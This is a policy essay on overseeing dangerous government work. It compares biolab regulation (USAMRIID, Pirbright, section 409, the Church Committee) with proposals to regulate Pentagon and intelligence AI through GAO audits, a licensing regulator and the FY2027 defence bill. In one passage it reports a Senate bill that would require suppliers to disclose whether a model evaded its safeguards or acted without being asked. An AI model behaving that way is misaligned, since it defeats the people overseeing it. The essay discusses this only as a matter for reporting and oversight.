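These rules would have made the CIA's secret poison store illegal. Saxitoxin, the main poison in the CIA's shellfish toxin, is now a select agent. A laboratory that leaves the programme must document that it destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered laboratory. But the regulator would still have had trouble finding an unregistered store. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a summary of a federal notice, select agents have turned up in unregistered facilities at least 100 times since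 2003.

The programme has one check that doesn't depend on the holder's honesty. A laboratory needs approval to send a select agent to another laboratory, and the regulator approved 231 transfers in 2024. Someone who wants to keep a secret stock must isolate the agent themselves or find a supplier who is also willing to break the law.

### The halt at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick, develops vaccines and treatments for dangerous infections. It is the only Defense Department laboratory equipped for viruses that need the highest level of containment, such as Ebola. In May 2018 the plant that sterilised its wastewater with steam failed after a flood. The institute switched to chemical treatment. This required many changes to its buildings and working practices, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that’s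 working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019).

The regulator seems to have tried a milder penalty first. The Federal Select Agent Program reported that a laboratory it had partly suspended in 2018 kept failing to meet the safety rules, so it suspended the laboratory fully in 2019. The report does not name the laboratory, but the sequence fits USAMRIID. CDC inspectors visited the institute in June 2019, and the full suspension began on July 18. Maryland Matters reported three reasons: staff had not followed local procedures, some had missed regular retraining, and the new wastewater system did not meet federal standards.

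The CDC initially refused to explain the suspension, citing national security. ABC7, a Washington television station, later obtained the CDC's findings from that year's inspections. One worker had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without a respirator while colleagues performed procedures on a primate. The CDC concluded that this had exposed the worker to an airborne select agent. Staff had also propped open a door while removing waste, which could have let contaminated air reach people who did not normally wear respirators. The findings also included an inaccurate record for one toxin and, less seriously, cracks in a ceiling.

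Inspectors watched video of staff at work to find these problems. They could not have found most of them by reading the institute's written procedures, which forbade some of what the staff were doing. Auditors of government AI could do the equivalent by comparing an agency's policy with logs of what its staff asked a model to do and how they used the answers. For example, a policy might require an analyst to review every name that a surveillance model flags, while the logs show analysts approving hundreds of names a minute.

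The CDC partly lifted the suspension in November 2019. According to the U.S. Army (2020), Army leaders and the CDC then had to approve each set of studies in advance. After another site visit, the CDC fully restored the registration in a letter dated March 27, 2020. The suspension had lasted just over eight months and was total for about the first half. Research on the new coronavirus continued throughout because that virus was not a select agent.

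The Army also stated that employees' health had never been at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the CDC's finding that a worker had been exposed, although the regulator recorded no illness from any laboratory release in 2019. People who had only the Army's account would have thought the problem was mostly with the plumbing.

The Pentagon held back $104 million from USAMRIID and another Army laboratory, citing the suspension and financial problems at both (Roll Call, *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons*, 2020). When the CDC lifted the suspension, four Maryland members of Congress who had championed the institute announced the decision and called for the institute to receive its funding quickly because of the pandemic (Roll Call, *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say*, 2020). The CDC probably felt some pressure to reopen a laboratory that could help, but there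 is no evidence that it lowered its standards. The CDC belongs to the health department, so the Army could not overrule or remove its inspectors.

### The leak the inspectors missed

The same regulator had been much worse at noticing the danger before the flood. The investigative reporter Alison Young, in *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*, describes a 1953 sterilisation plant in such bad condition that workers kept its basement tanks about half full to stop them leaking from the top. A replacement costing more than $30 million had failed in 2016. CDC inspectors visited the old plant every year and apparently never recognised how bad it was.

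Samuel Edwin, the head of the CDC's regulatory programme, had been responsible for compliance at USAMRIID for eight years. The CDC hired him two years before the flood. Edwin said he had not known about any leaks while he worked at USAMRIID, and Young does not show that he treated it leniently as a regulator. People who understand this sort of laboratory have often worked in one, and the same will be true of military AI. A regulator can still keep new staff off cases involving their former employers.

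The worst spill happened three days after the CDC's inspectors finished checking the flooded plant. On May 25, 2018, an outdoor tank sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilised wastewater near an open storm drain that empties into a creek in the city of Frederick. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, saw it and phoned the base. Workers checked hours later and saw no leak, so nobody took further action. The base's commanders heard of the spill only when the employee came back with photographs the following Wednesday.

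The regulator, the CDC, then let USAMRIID investigate its own accident and report the result. The institute tested the site about a week after the spill, by which time it had rained, and found no pathogens. It took Young months to learn that this result was based on five swabs. If a tenth of the surface had carried live organisms, five perfectly accurate swabs taken at random spots would still have missed them 59% of the time (0.9^5). The swabs were therefore weak evidence, although the water had probably diluted any pathogens enough to make infection unlikely.

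### Pirbright and the ministry's conflict of interest

The people in charge already knew about the fault behind Britain's worst recent laboratory leak, so independent inspectors would not have needed nine months to find it. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely harms people, but it spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and an outbreak in 2001 had led Britain to slaughter millions of animals. In August 2007 the disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the Pirbright laboratories. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, shared the site with Merial, a vaccine maker. The virus was a strain that no longer circulated in nature, but both the institute and Merial used it.

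The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and concluded that live virus had probably leaked out of old drains on the way to the site's treatment tank, and that construction vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. A separate review by the microbiologist Brian Spratt found that people had worried about the drains for years. The institute, Merial and Defra, the agriculture ministry, had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money.

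Defra licensed and inspected the site, but it also paid for much of the institute's research and relied on its laboratories to diagnose animal diseases. If an inspector had demanded new drains, Defra might have had to help pay for them. Closing the site would have deprived the ministry of services it needed. These interests could have made a strict decision less likely even if everyone acted honestly.

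Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chairman of Britain's Health and Safety Commission, reviewed the rules for the government and reported in December 2007. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over the inspections and that Britain combine its separate rules for human and animal pathogens. The government agreed, and HSE took over inspection in 2008, although Defra at first still issued the licences. HSE had suitable staff because it already inspected laboratories that worked with human diseases, and it did not depend on Pirbright's research.

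The two leaks had similar physical causes, but the regulators failed for different reasons. The CDC was independent of the Army but apparently did not know that Fort Detrick's tanks were failing. Defra knew about the problems with Pirbright's drains but had reasons to tolerate them. Moving inspections to HSE addressed the problem at Pirbright, but a similar change would not have helped much at Fort Detrick, where inspectors needed to examine the pipes.

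### When the regulator owns laboratories

GAO found a milder version of Defra's conflict in the American programme. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture help regulate laboratories that work with select agents, including their own departments' laboratories. In a 2017 report, GAO concluded that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The two agencies had tried to reduce the conflict by leading inspections of each other's laboratories, but had never formally assessed how well this worked. GAO compared the arrangement with Britain's, where HSE is a separate agency.

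An earlier GAO report, from 2016, gives some reason to think the conflict mattered. GAO examined cases in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely before treating it as safe, as Dugway did with its anthrax. The regulator knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found another 11. The programme did not ask laboratories to identify this kind of failure on its reporting form, so officials could not easily search for it. GAO also found that officials had referred some laboratories to investigators but had not referred two 2014 incidents at the CDC's parent department. Two cases cannot prove favouritism, especially since the programme lacked consistent written criteria for referrals, which would have made favouritism easier to spot.

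In 2018, GAO followed up on the Dugway shipments with a report on the Pentagon's laboratories. It found that the Pentagon had carried out about half of the 35 recommendations from the Army's investigation and was working on the rest, but had no method for measuring whether the changes were making the laboratories safer.

### GAO's report on Pentagon AI

Eight years later, GAO made much the same criticism of the Pentagon's AI. A Senate committee had asked it to review how the department was carrying out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make military AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The policy is based on six principles from a 2021 memorandum and 64 tasks from a 2022 plan. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles were "a memo" and lacked the force of a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report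 shows*, 2026).

GAO's auditors asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) names them: the five armed services that belong to the department, two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (NGA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency). The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its descriptions of the ten uses through March 2026.

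| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| A body to oversee the AI | 9 had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI principles | 4 had none for this use |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

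The last row is easy to misread, because a team that has identified risks may have looked harder than one that has found none. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a model that worked in testing can fail when an enemy changes tactics. However, some projects were still at an early stage, and their teams may not yet have made a decision about monitoring.

The ten uses were less than 3% of the 378 the Pentagon had reported, and GAO warned that its results do not represent the whole department. The answers also came from officials describing their own projects. Auditors can use a survey like this to find projects with no monitoring plan, but not to check whether a targeting model misidentifies ambulances as troop carriers.

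In written comments to GAO, the Marine Corps said that the department's tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Officials who want to follow the policy may therefore lack the tools and information to do so, and this is most likely on projects that outsiders can't examine.

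GAO's findings about the central office were firmer because they did not depend on ten examples. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the division that supports Responsible AI, including one for an ethicist. In February 2026, only three were filled. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being reorganised.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a guide to generative AI. Four organisations told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for instance, was designing its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council has started meeting again, but it still has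 no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

The Pentagon had also fallen behind its own plan. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this completion rate of about 55% with the department's published target of 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025, several months earlier. The AI office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made the department's AI more trustworthy, so even completing all of them would have shown little about safety.

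GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address its staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on cooperation and the AI workforce. The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with both new recommendations. It had implemented neither by October 22, but only eight days had passed. A more serious concern is that it agreed to address its staffing needs while its own officials expected the vacancies to remain.

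The Pentagon's record on earlier recommendations is mixed. GAO had asked it to review its AI strategy regularly, and the department established a yearly process in March 2024. But the department only partly agreed when GAO asked it for a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and by September 2025 it had sent no update on its plan. Writing a new procedure is cheaper than finding and paying experts. Of the two new reforms, the department is therefore more likely to adopt a charter for the council, which is probably the less useful one.

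The department's leaders also disagree with GAO about the main danger. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His AI strategy that month, as GAO describes it, redefined Responsible AI to require models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Leaving seven oversight jobs empty may not save the department much time, though Hegseth is right that a slow committee can leave troops with worse equipment than their enemies.

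GAO was also slow. Its audit took two years, and the survey closed four months before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. By comparison, the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 working days to issue an inspection report in 2025. Its inspectors check one laboratory at a time against fixed rules, which is a much smaller job than auditing a whole department.

### How much an auditor can see

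GAO can look at some secret AI projects. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of how agencies buy AI, GAO chose four Pentagon projects from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The public has no equivalent list because, as GAO notes, the Pentagon is exempt from the rule that makes other agencies publish inventories of their AI. But even cleared auditors can only choose from what the Pentagon has listed, and Pentagon officials think the true number of AI uses is probably higher than 378.

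An auditor's legal right to information is also less useful when agencies ignore it. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes GAO's 18-month audit of the computer access that six civilian agencies gave to teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting organisation. Four agencies gave incomplete answers, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to the requests about access. A lawyer for one agency argued that GAO had no authority to audit it at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO insisted it had a clear right to the information, but when it published its report, it still could not determine how much access the teams had.

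GAO can sue for records, but not for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An intelligence agency that refused to discuss a model would therefore be in a stronger position than the Small Business Administration was. GAO's staff are at least well protected from the agencies they audit. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. This makes it easier for GAO to publish embarrassing findings, including that an agency would not answer.

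### Who could halt a defence AI system

No public law gives an independent regulator the power to license or stop an AI system in a US defence or intelligence agency. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, but those officials and the Pentagon's test office are part of the department seeking the weapons. Inspectors general and GAO can only recommend changes. The White House's framework for testing commercial models is voluntary. A court could order an agency to stop using a system, but someone affected by it would first have to learn enough to sue. Congress can forbid a project or refuse to fund it, but it does not inspect and license individual systems.

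The European Union's AI Act sets rules for risky AI and lets national authorities enforce them, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The best argument for a regulator is that Congress has already imposed one on military laboratories. When the CDC stopped work at USAMRIID, few people thought it had usurped the president's command of the armed forces. The Army lost time and money, but it fixed the problems and reopened its laboratory. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model before an agency uses it to choose targets or select people for surveillance, and suspend the model if its error rate proved much higher than reported.

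The comparison is imperfect because USAMRIID was doing research in peacetime. A regulator that switched off a missile defence system during an attack could get people killed, even if its technical objection was correct. Congress could avoid much of this danger by having the regulator license development and first use, while leaving decisions during an operation to commanders. It could also allow partial suspensions. If a model identified ships reliably but often mistook trucks for missile launchers, the regulator could forbid its use on land targets and let the navy keep using it against ships.

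A new body would also need to be a practical size. If it inspected each of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses every two years, it would make 189 visits a year, slightly fewer than the select agent programme made in 2024. Many of those uses, such as sorting travel receipts, probably pose too little danger to need a licence. The intelligence agencies' systems would add an unknown number of visits.

### What a regulator would need

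Congress would first have to define which systems need a licence. Regulators can list anthrax by name, but the danger of an AI model depends heavily on what an agency does with it. The same model might summarise press reports in one office and recommend air strikes in another. A licence should therefore cover a model together with its use. An agency should need a new licence if it retrains the model, makes it refuse fewer requests or uses it for a more dangerous task. Requiring approval for every small change would be a mistake, because an agency might then put off fixing a known fault.

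The law would also need to give the regulator specific standards to enforce. "Responsible AI" is too vague a standard for deciding whether a surveillance model should stay in service. A rule could instead require an agency to state its maximum acceptable error rate, test the model under realistic conditions and report serious failures within a fixed time. The regulator should be able to enter a site and read its records without the agency's permission, as select agent inspectors can.

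Pirbright suggests that such a body should not sit inside an agency with a stake in the AI it oversees. The Super Intelligence Office promotes military AI systems, so it should not license those systems. The National Security Agency has skilled testers, but it also wants to use the models. The Department of Energy has secure laboratories and powerful computers, but it now sponsors its own AI models. Congress could set up a separate agency with its own budget. That agency could borrow specialists from these organizations, provided that they did not review their own employers' systems.

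Outside regulators of secret government work need security clearances, which are difficult to arrange but have a precedent. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose cleared experts have for decades examined safety at the sites that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. The board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. An AI regulator would need the same access to sites, and also access to compartmented projects. A few of its staff would need clearance for every project, so that no agency could hide one by leaving them off the access list.

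The regulator could copy the select agent programme's rule on transfers, so that it does not depend on the agencies alone to learn of projects. A company would have to notify the regulator before delivering a model's weights to a defence or intelligence agency, or before training a model for one. The regulator could then compare the companies' notices with the agencies' applications. This check could still miss an agency that trained a model entirely by itself or downloaded one with open weights.

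The regulator's staff would also need enough computing power to run their own tests on classified systems. Otherwise they would be like the CDC after the Fort Detrick spill, which approved a plan and waited for the institute to report the results of its five swabs. Government contracts would have to guarantee the regulator information about how a company trained its model, since the Air Force has found that suppliers do not always share it. Agencies could negotiate these terms before buying, when a company still wants the sale.

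Congress would probably insist on letting the defence secretary overrule a suspension in an emergency. The secretary should have to give Congress written reasons within days, and the override should expire unless the secretary renews it. The agency could keep using the model in the meantime but would have to preserve the logs so the regulator could check afterwards whether the danger had been real.

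## Legislatures

Congress could create the regulator that military AI lacks, and its own powers exceed those of an inspector general or GAO. It can ban a weapon, refuse to fund it and compel officials to testify. It used all these powers against American chemical and biological weapons research, but usually years after the dangerous work had started, because most members had not known about it.

### Skull Valley

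On March 13, 1968, the Army tested nerve agent outdoors at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Over the next few days, ranchers in nearby Skull Valley began finding sick sheep. About 6,000 sheep died or were so ill that the ranchers killed them.

The Army first denied that it had run any test that could have been responsible. On March 21 the office of Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon fact sheet that confirmed the test, which the Army apparently had not meant the public to see. Federal health scientists in Atlanta then matched a chemical in samples from the valley to the Army's agent. The Army compensated the ranchers but never accepted legal responsibility. Army researchers called the evidence "incontrovertible" in a 1970 report, which the public did not see until 1998.

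Congress took more than a year to investigate. Representative Richard McCarthy of New York began questioning the Army in early 1969 after seeing a television documentary about its weapons. In May, a House subcommittee held hearings on open-air testing, where Army witnesses nearly conceded that their agent had killed the sheep. Another subcommittee examined an Army plan to send thousands of tons of old chemical weapons across the country by train and dump them in the Atlantic. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the plan and recommended destroying most of the weapons on land instead.

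The Senate voted unanimously in August 1969 to restrict the tests and shipments. The restrictions became section 409 of that year's military procurement law, Public Law 91-121. Nixon signed the law on November 19, six days before he renounced biological weapons.

### What section 409 brought into the open

Section 409, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2024), bars the Pentagon from spending money on an open-air test or shipment of a lethal chemical or biological warfare agent in the United States until it completes several steps. The defence secretary must first decide that national security requires the test or shipment, then give the details to the health secretary, who can ask the Surgeon General to review the danger to the public. The Pentagon must adopt the precautions that the reviewers recommend. Before this law, outside health officials became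 involved at Skull Valley only after the sheep died.

The Pentagon must also notify the leaders of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before a test and 10 days before a shipment, and warn the governor of every state on the route. In August 1970 the Army sent old nerve-agent rockets by train from Alabama and Kentucky to the North Carolina coast and loaded them onto a ship to be sunk at sea. Because the plan was public, Florida's governor and an environmental group could sue. They lost, and the Army sank the ship off Florida. But in October Congress extended the review and notice rules to disposal, and required the military to make chemical and biological agents harmless before disposing of them, except in an emergency.

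The defence secretary had to tell Congress, at first every six months and later every year, how much the Pentagon had spent on research and testing of chemical and biological agents, including nonlethal ones. The U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994) also required him to explain the purpose of each expenditure and why it was necessary. The report gave members of Congress a figure they could question or cut.

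The law also covered weapons abroad. In July 1969 a nerve-agent leak had made about two dozen Americans ill on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule, and revealed that the United States stored chemical weapons there. Section 409 required the Pentagon to notify a foreign government before deploying such weapons on its territory. For places under American control, it had to notify Congress instead.

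Officials took the law seriously. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), prepared for the White House, listed section 409 first among the relevant laws and bills. Open-air testing of lethal agents in the United States stopped in 1969 and, as far as the public record shows, has not resumed. Besides the law, Nixon's change of policy and the Army's embarrassment over the sheep probably contributed.

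The law had large exceptions. The president could override the Surgeon General's advice if it would have prevented a test, though he had to explain his decision to Congress. He could also suspend all of section 409 during any national emergency, including one he had declared himself. The emergency President Truman declared during the Korean War was still in force in 1969, so Nixon could have suspended the section almost as soon as he signed it.

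Congress was most effective when the Army needed money for something it could not hide. In the 1970s the Army wanted to produce binary chemical weapons, a new design intended to be safer to store. A 1975 law blocked production unless the president certified that it was essential to the national interest. In 1983 Congress ruled out production for another two years and ordered the Army to make one old artillery shell useless for every new binary shell or bomb. Production did not begin until December 1987.

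### The Church Committee

The Church Committee could investigate far more deeply than the committees that had held the Skull Valley hearings. The Senate created the committee in January 1975, after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. It had 11 members and could subpoena witnesses and documents. Its staff, which peaked at about 150, interviewed some 800 people and collected more than 110,000 pages of documents.

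Members of Congress had usually heard about secret programmes through agency briefings. Church's staff had to negotiate for many of the papers, but they read original files and questioned the officials who had written them. This made it much harder for a witness to improvise. When Nathan Gordon testified about the CIA's shellfish toxin, for example, the senators already had the memorandum he had drafted five years earlier.

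The committee also held some of its hearings in public, so voters could hear senior officials contradict one another under oath. However, when a parallel House committee under Otis Pike finished its report in January 1976, the full House voted to keep it secret until the president had cleared it. Someone leaked it to the press within weeks.

Before 1975 a few senior members of other committees supervised the CIA informally, and some preferred not to know much. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of them, said in 1956 that the CIA was willing to talk but that he was reluctant to ask. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Both have full-time staff with security clearances. Since 1980 the law has required intelligence agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed".

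The permanent intelligence committees are the Church Committee's most important legacy for AI. An intelligence agency that adapts a commercial model today must by law report significant activities to these committees, which also help set its budget. When MKULTRA started in 1953, no committee had a comparable right to know about it, and Congress learned the main facts only 22 years later.

### Tests on cities and ships' crews

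In late 1976, newspapers reported that the Army had secretly released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950. A Senate health subcommittee under Edward Kennedy held hearings in March and May 1977. The Army gave the subcommittee a list of 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, at sites including the New York subway and Washington's National Airport. About 80 used live bacteria that the Army considered harmless.

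Some scientists who testified doubted that the bacteria were harmless to people already ill. Soon after the San Francisco test, 11 patients at a local hospital had developed infections with one of the species the Army had used, and one died. The Army denied any connection, and his family later lost a lawsuit against the government. It is still unclear whether the test caused the infections, partly because the patients' doctors did not know about the test.

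Section 409 would probably not have required advance notice of these tests even if Congress had passed it in 1949. Its notice rule covered lethal chemicals and biological "warfare" agents, and the Army could have argued that a harmless substitute was neither. In July 1977, eight years after the last of the tests listed at the hearings, Congress addressed this gap with a rule covering "any chemical or biological agent". The Pentagon had to notify local officials at least 30 days before a test on a civilian population. It also had to give the armed services committees its plans for any experiment on human subjects.

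Tests on American sailors stayed secret even longer. Between 1962 and the early 1970s the Pentagon ran about 50 tests under Project 112. The tests at sea, called Shipboard Hazard and Defense (SHAD), examined how well warships could detect and withstand a chemical or biological attack. Most used substitutes, but some used real nerve agents or pathogens. The programme involved nearly 6,000 service members, many of whom later said nobody had told them what the tests contained.

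Veterans began asking about their exposure in the 1990s. Mike Thompson, a California representative who took up their case, recalled that the Pentagon first denied the project had existed, then said it had used only harmless substitutes, and finally admitted it had used live agents. The Pentagon released the first details in 2001 and many more in 2002, when committees in both houses held hearings. That December Congress ordered the department to identify the tests and the people exposed, and give that information to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

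Later medical studies found no clear evidence that the tests had caused lasting illness, but the sailors' doctors could have used the information thirty years earlier. Section 409 did not help them because most of the tests came before it and Congress had not required the Pentagon to report on past work. The spending reports did not have to include experiments on people until 1982.

### Why reporting duties missed so much

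Agencies can meet some reporting duties by telling very few people. The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to the party leaders in each house of Congress and the senior members of the intelligence committees, eight people in all. The defence secretary may similarly limit notice of some compartmented military projects, known as waived special access programmes, to the senior members of the defence committees.

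The members who attend such briefings may not be able to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, learned about a secret programme to monitor Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter. The problem would be worse with an AI model, because a member would have to know which test results to ask for.

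Congress also cut its own technical staff in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed about 200 people to advise it on science. GAO has since rebuilt some of this expertise, but its specialists can help only if members are allowed to tell them about the project.

An agency also usually decides whether an event is serious enough to report. A 2016 law, passed after Dugway's anthrax shipments, gave the Pentagon 15 days to notify Congress after reporting a lost or leaked select agent to the regulator. In 2023 Congress extended this to 45 days and required notice of a leak only if a Pentagon official judged that the agent had escaped into the environment or exposed workers in a way that threatened public safety. An official at a laboratory like Fort Detrick might well conclude that a spill posed no such threat.

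A better rule in the same 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within seven days if it stops work at one of its high-containment laboratories for safety or security reasons, and to describe how it is looking for the cause. The rule is better because officials can hardly dispute that a laboratory has stopped work, whereas they can argue for months about whether a leak was dangerous. It came late, more than four years after the CDC halted work at USAMRIID. Congress could require the same notice when a defence agency takes an AI model out of service because of a safety problem.

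Reporting duties can also disappear without much debate. In 1996, Congress repealed section 409's requirements for a spending report and a yearly account of experiments on people. It added that account to a different annual report in 1997, but let the Pentagon stop sending that report at the end of 2021. Such repeals are defensible because the Pentagon produces a great many reports, some of which have few readers. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the new defence bill, has a section that would repeal more reporting requirements.

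### The defence bill for 2027

Congress is most likely to put new rules on military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year. According to LawAI, a research group, the law for fiscal 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI and called for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that AI had its own subtitle in that law. The proposals for fiscal 2027 went further.

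The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a bill that encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy but would require commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon already has this rule in a directive, but it has never clearly defined the rule and could rewrite the directive by itself. The Senate text would put the rule into law and also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

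The committee also wanted an incident repository to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses can alert other units to a model's fault before anyone gets hurt.

The bill would ban AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that language into its draft.

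In May, a House subcommittee had proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House Armed Services Committee listed the programme alongside plans to deploy AI models faster and update the policy on autonomous systems. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the programme the first of its kind and noted that it included protected disclosures, but found other details vague.

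The bill then moved slowly. The House committee approved its version on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee's vote was 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). In July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare it only with the Senate committee's text.

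Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise on December 8. It was 4,110 pages long, and Congress had not yet passed it (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The House was preparing to take it up as a separate bill, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including money to keep the government open after that Friday. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of the AI provisions that the committees approved in June. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does include sections on the Pentagon's test office and its annual reports, a repository for test and evaluation, and a different testing route for some weapons, along with the year's intelligence authorisation act. Few members could have read all of this in three days, so most would have to rely on committee staff.

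Advocates disagreed about how strict the law should be. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust rules to make the department meet its safety, ethical and legal obligations. Hegseth's view that delay is more dangerous than imperfect AI supports less strict rules. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and the Senate committee's bill shows small signs of them. One section restricts the Air Force secretary's travel money until a briefing on a laboratory project takes place. Two others limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who is in charge of the Super Intelligence Office.

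### The October bill on frontier models

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, how they protect the models, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

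The two senators gave different reasons for the bill. Banks wanted to stop spies and disloyal employees from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is closer to Banks's concern. Combining the two concerns could help the bill pass, because a member who distrusts safety rules may still want to know about stolen model weights.

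### Comparing the bills with section 409

Both proposals have duties that resemble parts of section 409, but they mostly send information to the Pentagon or keep it there.

| Duty | Section 409 (1969) | Senate committee's AI text (June 2026) | Banks–Gillibrand bill (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | Spending and its purpose, to Congress every six months | Failures and near misses, in an incident repository | Companies confirm their information to the Pentagon every 90 days |
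| Outside scrutiny | Health department reviews the danger beforehand | Pentagon's own review process and test office | Pentagon examines its suppliers |
| Notice | 30 days before a test, 10 days before transport | Repository entries after an incident | 72 hours after discovering a security incident, 7 days for serious flaws |
| Means of stopping the activity | No money until the steps are complete | Operators can shut a system down | Pentagon's power as a customer |

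Congress could learn more from an incident repository than from a spending report, because a model's cost is a poor guide to how often it fails. But committee staff would need to search the repository directly to notice, for example, that three commands had reported the same fault. If they received only a yearly summary from the Pentagon, they would still rely on what the department chose to include.

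The Surgeon General did not work for the Army and had no stake in its weapons. The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that systems work against a capable enemy, but that office reports to the defence secretary. The administration's 2027 budget request would also cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress could give it more work while its funding falls.

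Section 409 required notice before a test, when Congress could still object, whereas the incident reports in the 2026 proposals would arrive after something had gone wrong. Congress could require advance notice of changes to a model that are serious enough to need a new licence from an AI regulator, since a 30-day wait before every update would be impractical. It could also copy section 409's presidential override for emergencies.

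The reach of each of these laws depends on its definitions. The Army's bacteria were arguably outside section 409 because the Army did not regard them as weapons. A law on autonomous weapons could fail to cover a model that reads intercepted messages and picks people to watch. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival proposals. The October bill would not cover a supplier with a $90 million contract, and a model an agency trained itself would have no supplier to report on it. Congress could avoid these gaps by basing the duty on what a model does to people, regardless of who built it or what the agency calls it.

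## Defectors, whistleblowers, victims and the press

Congress can question an agency only about work it has heard of. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from two scientists who helped run it. Russians learned of a new family of nerve agents from a chemist who went to a newspaper. A British family waited 51 years for a public finding on how an airman died in a government laboratory. None of these people was an official overseer, and most took serious risks to speak.

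### Pasechnik and Alibek

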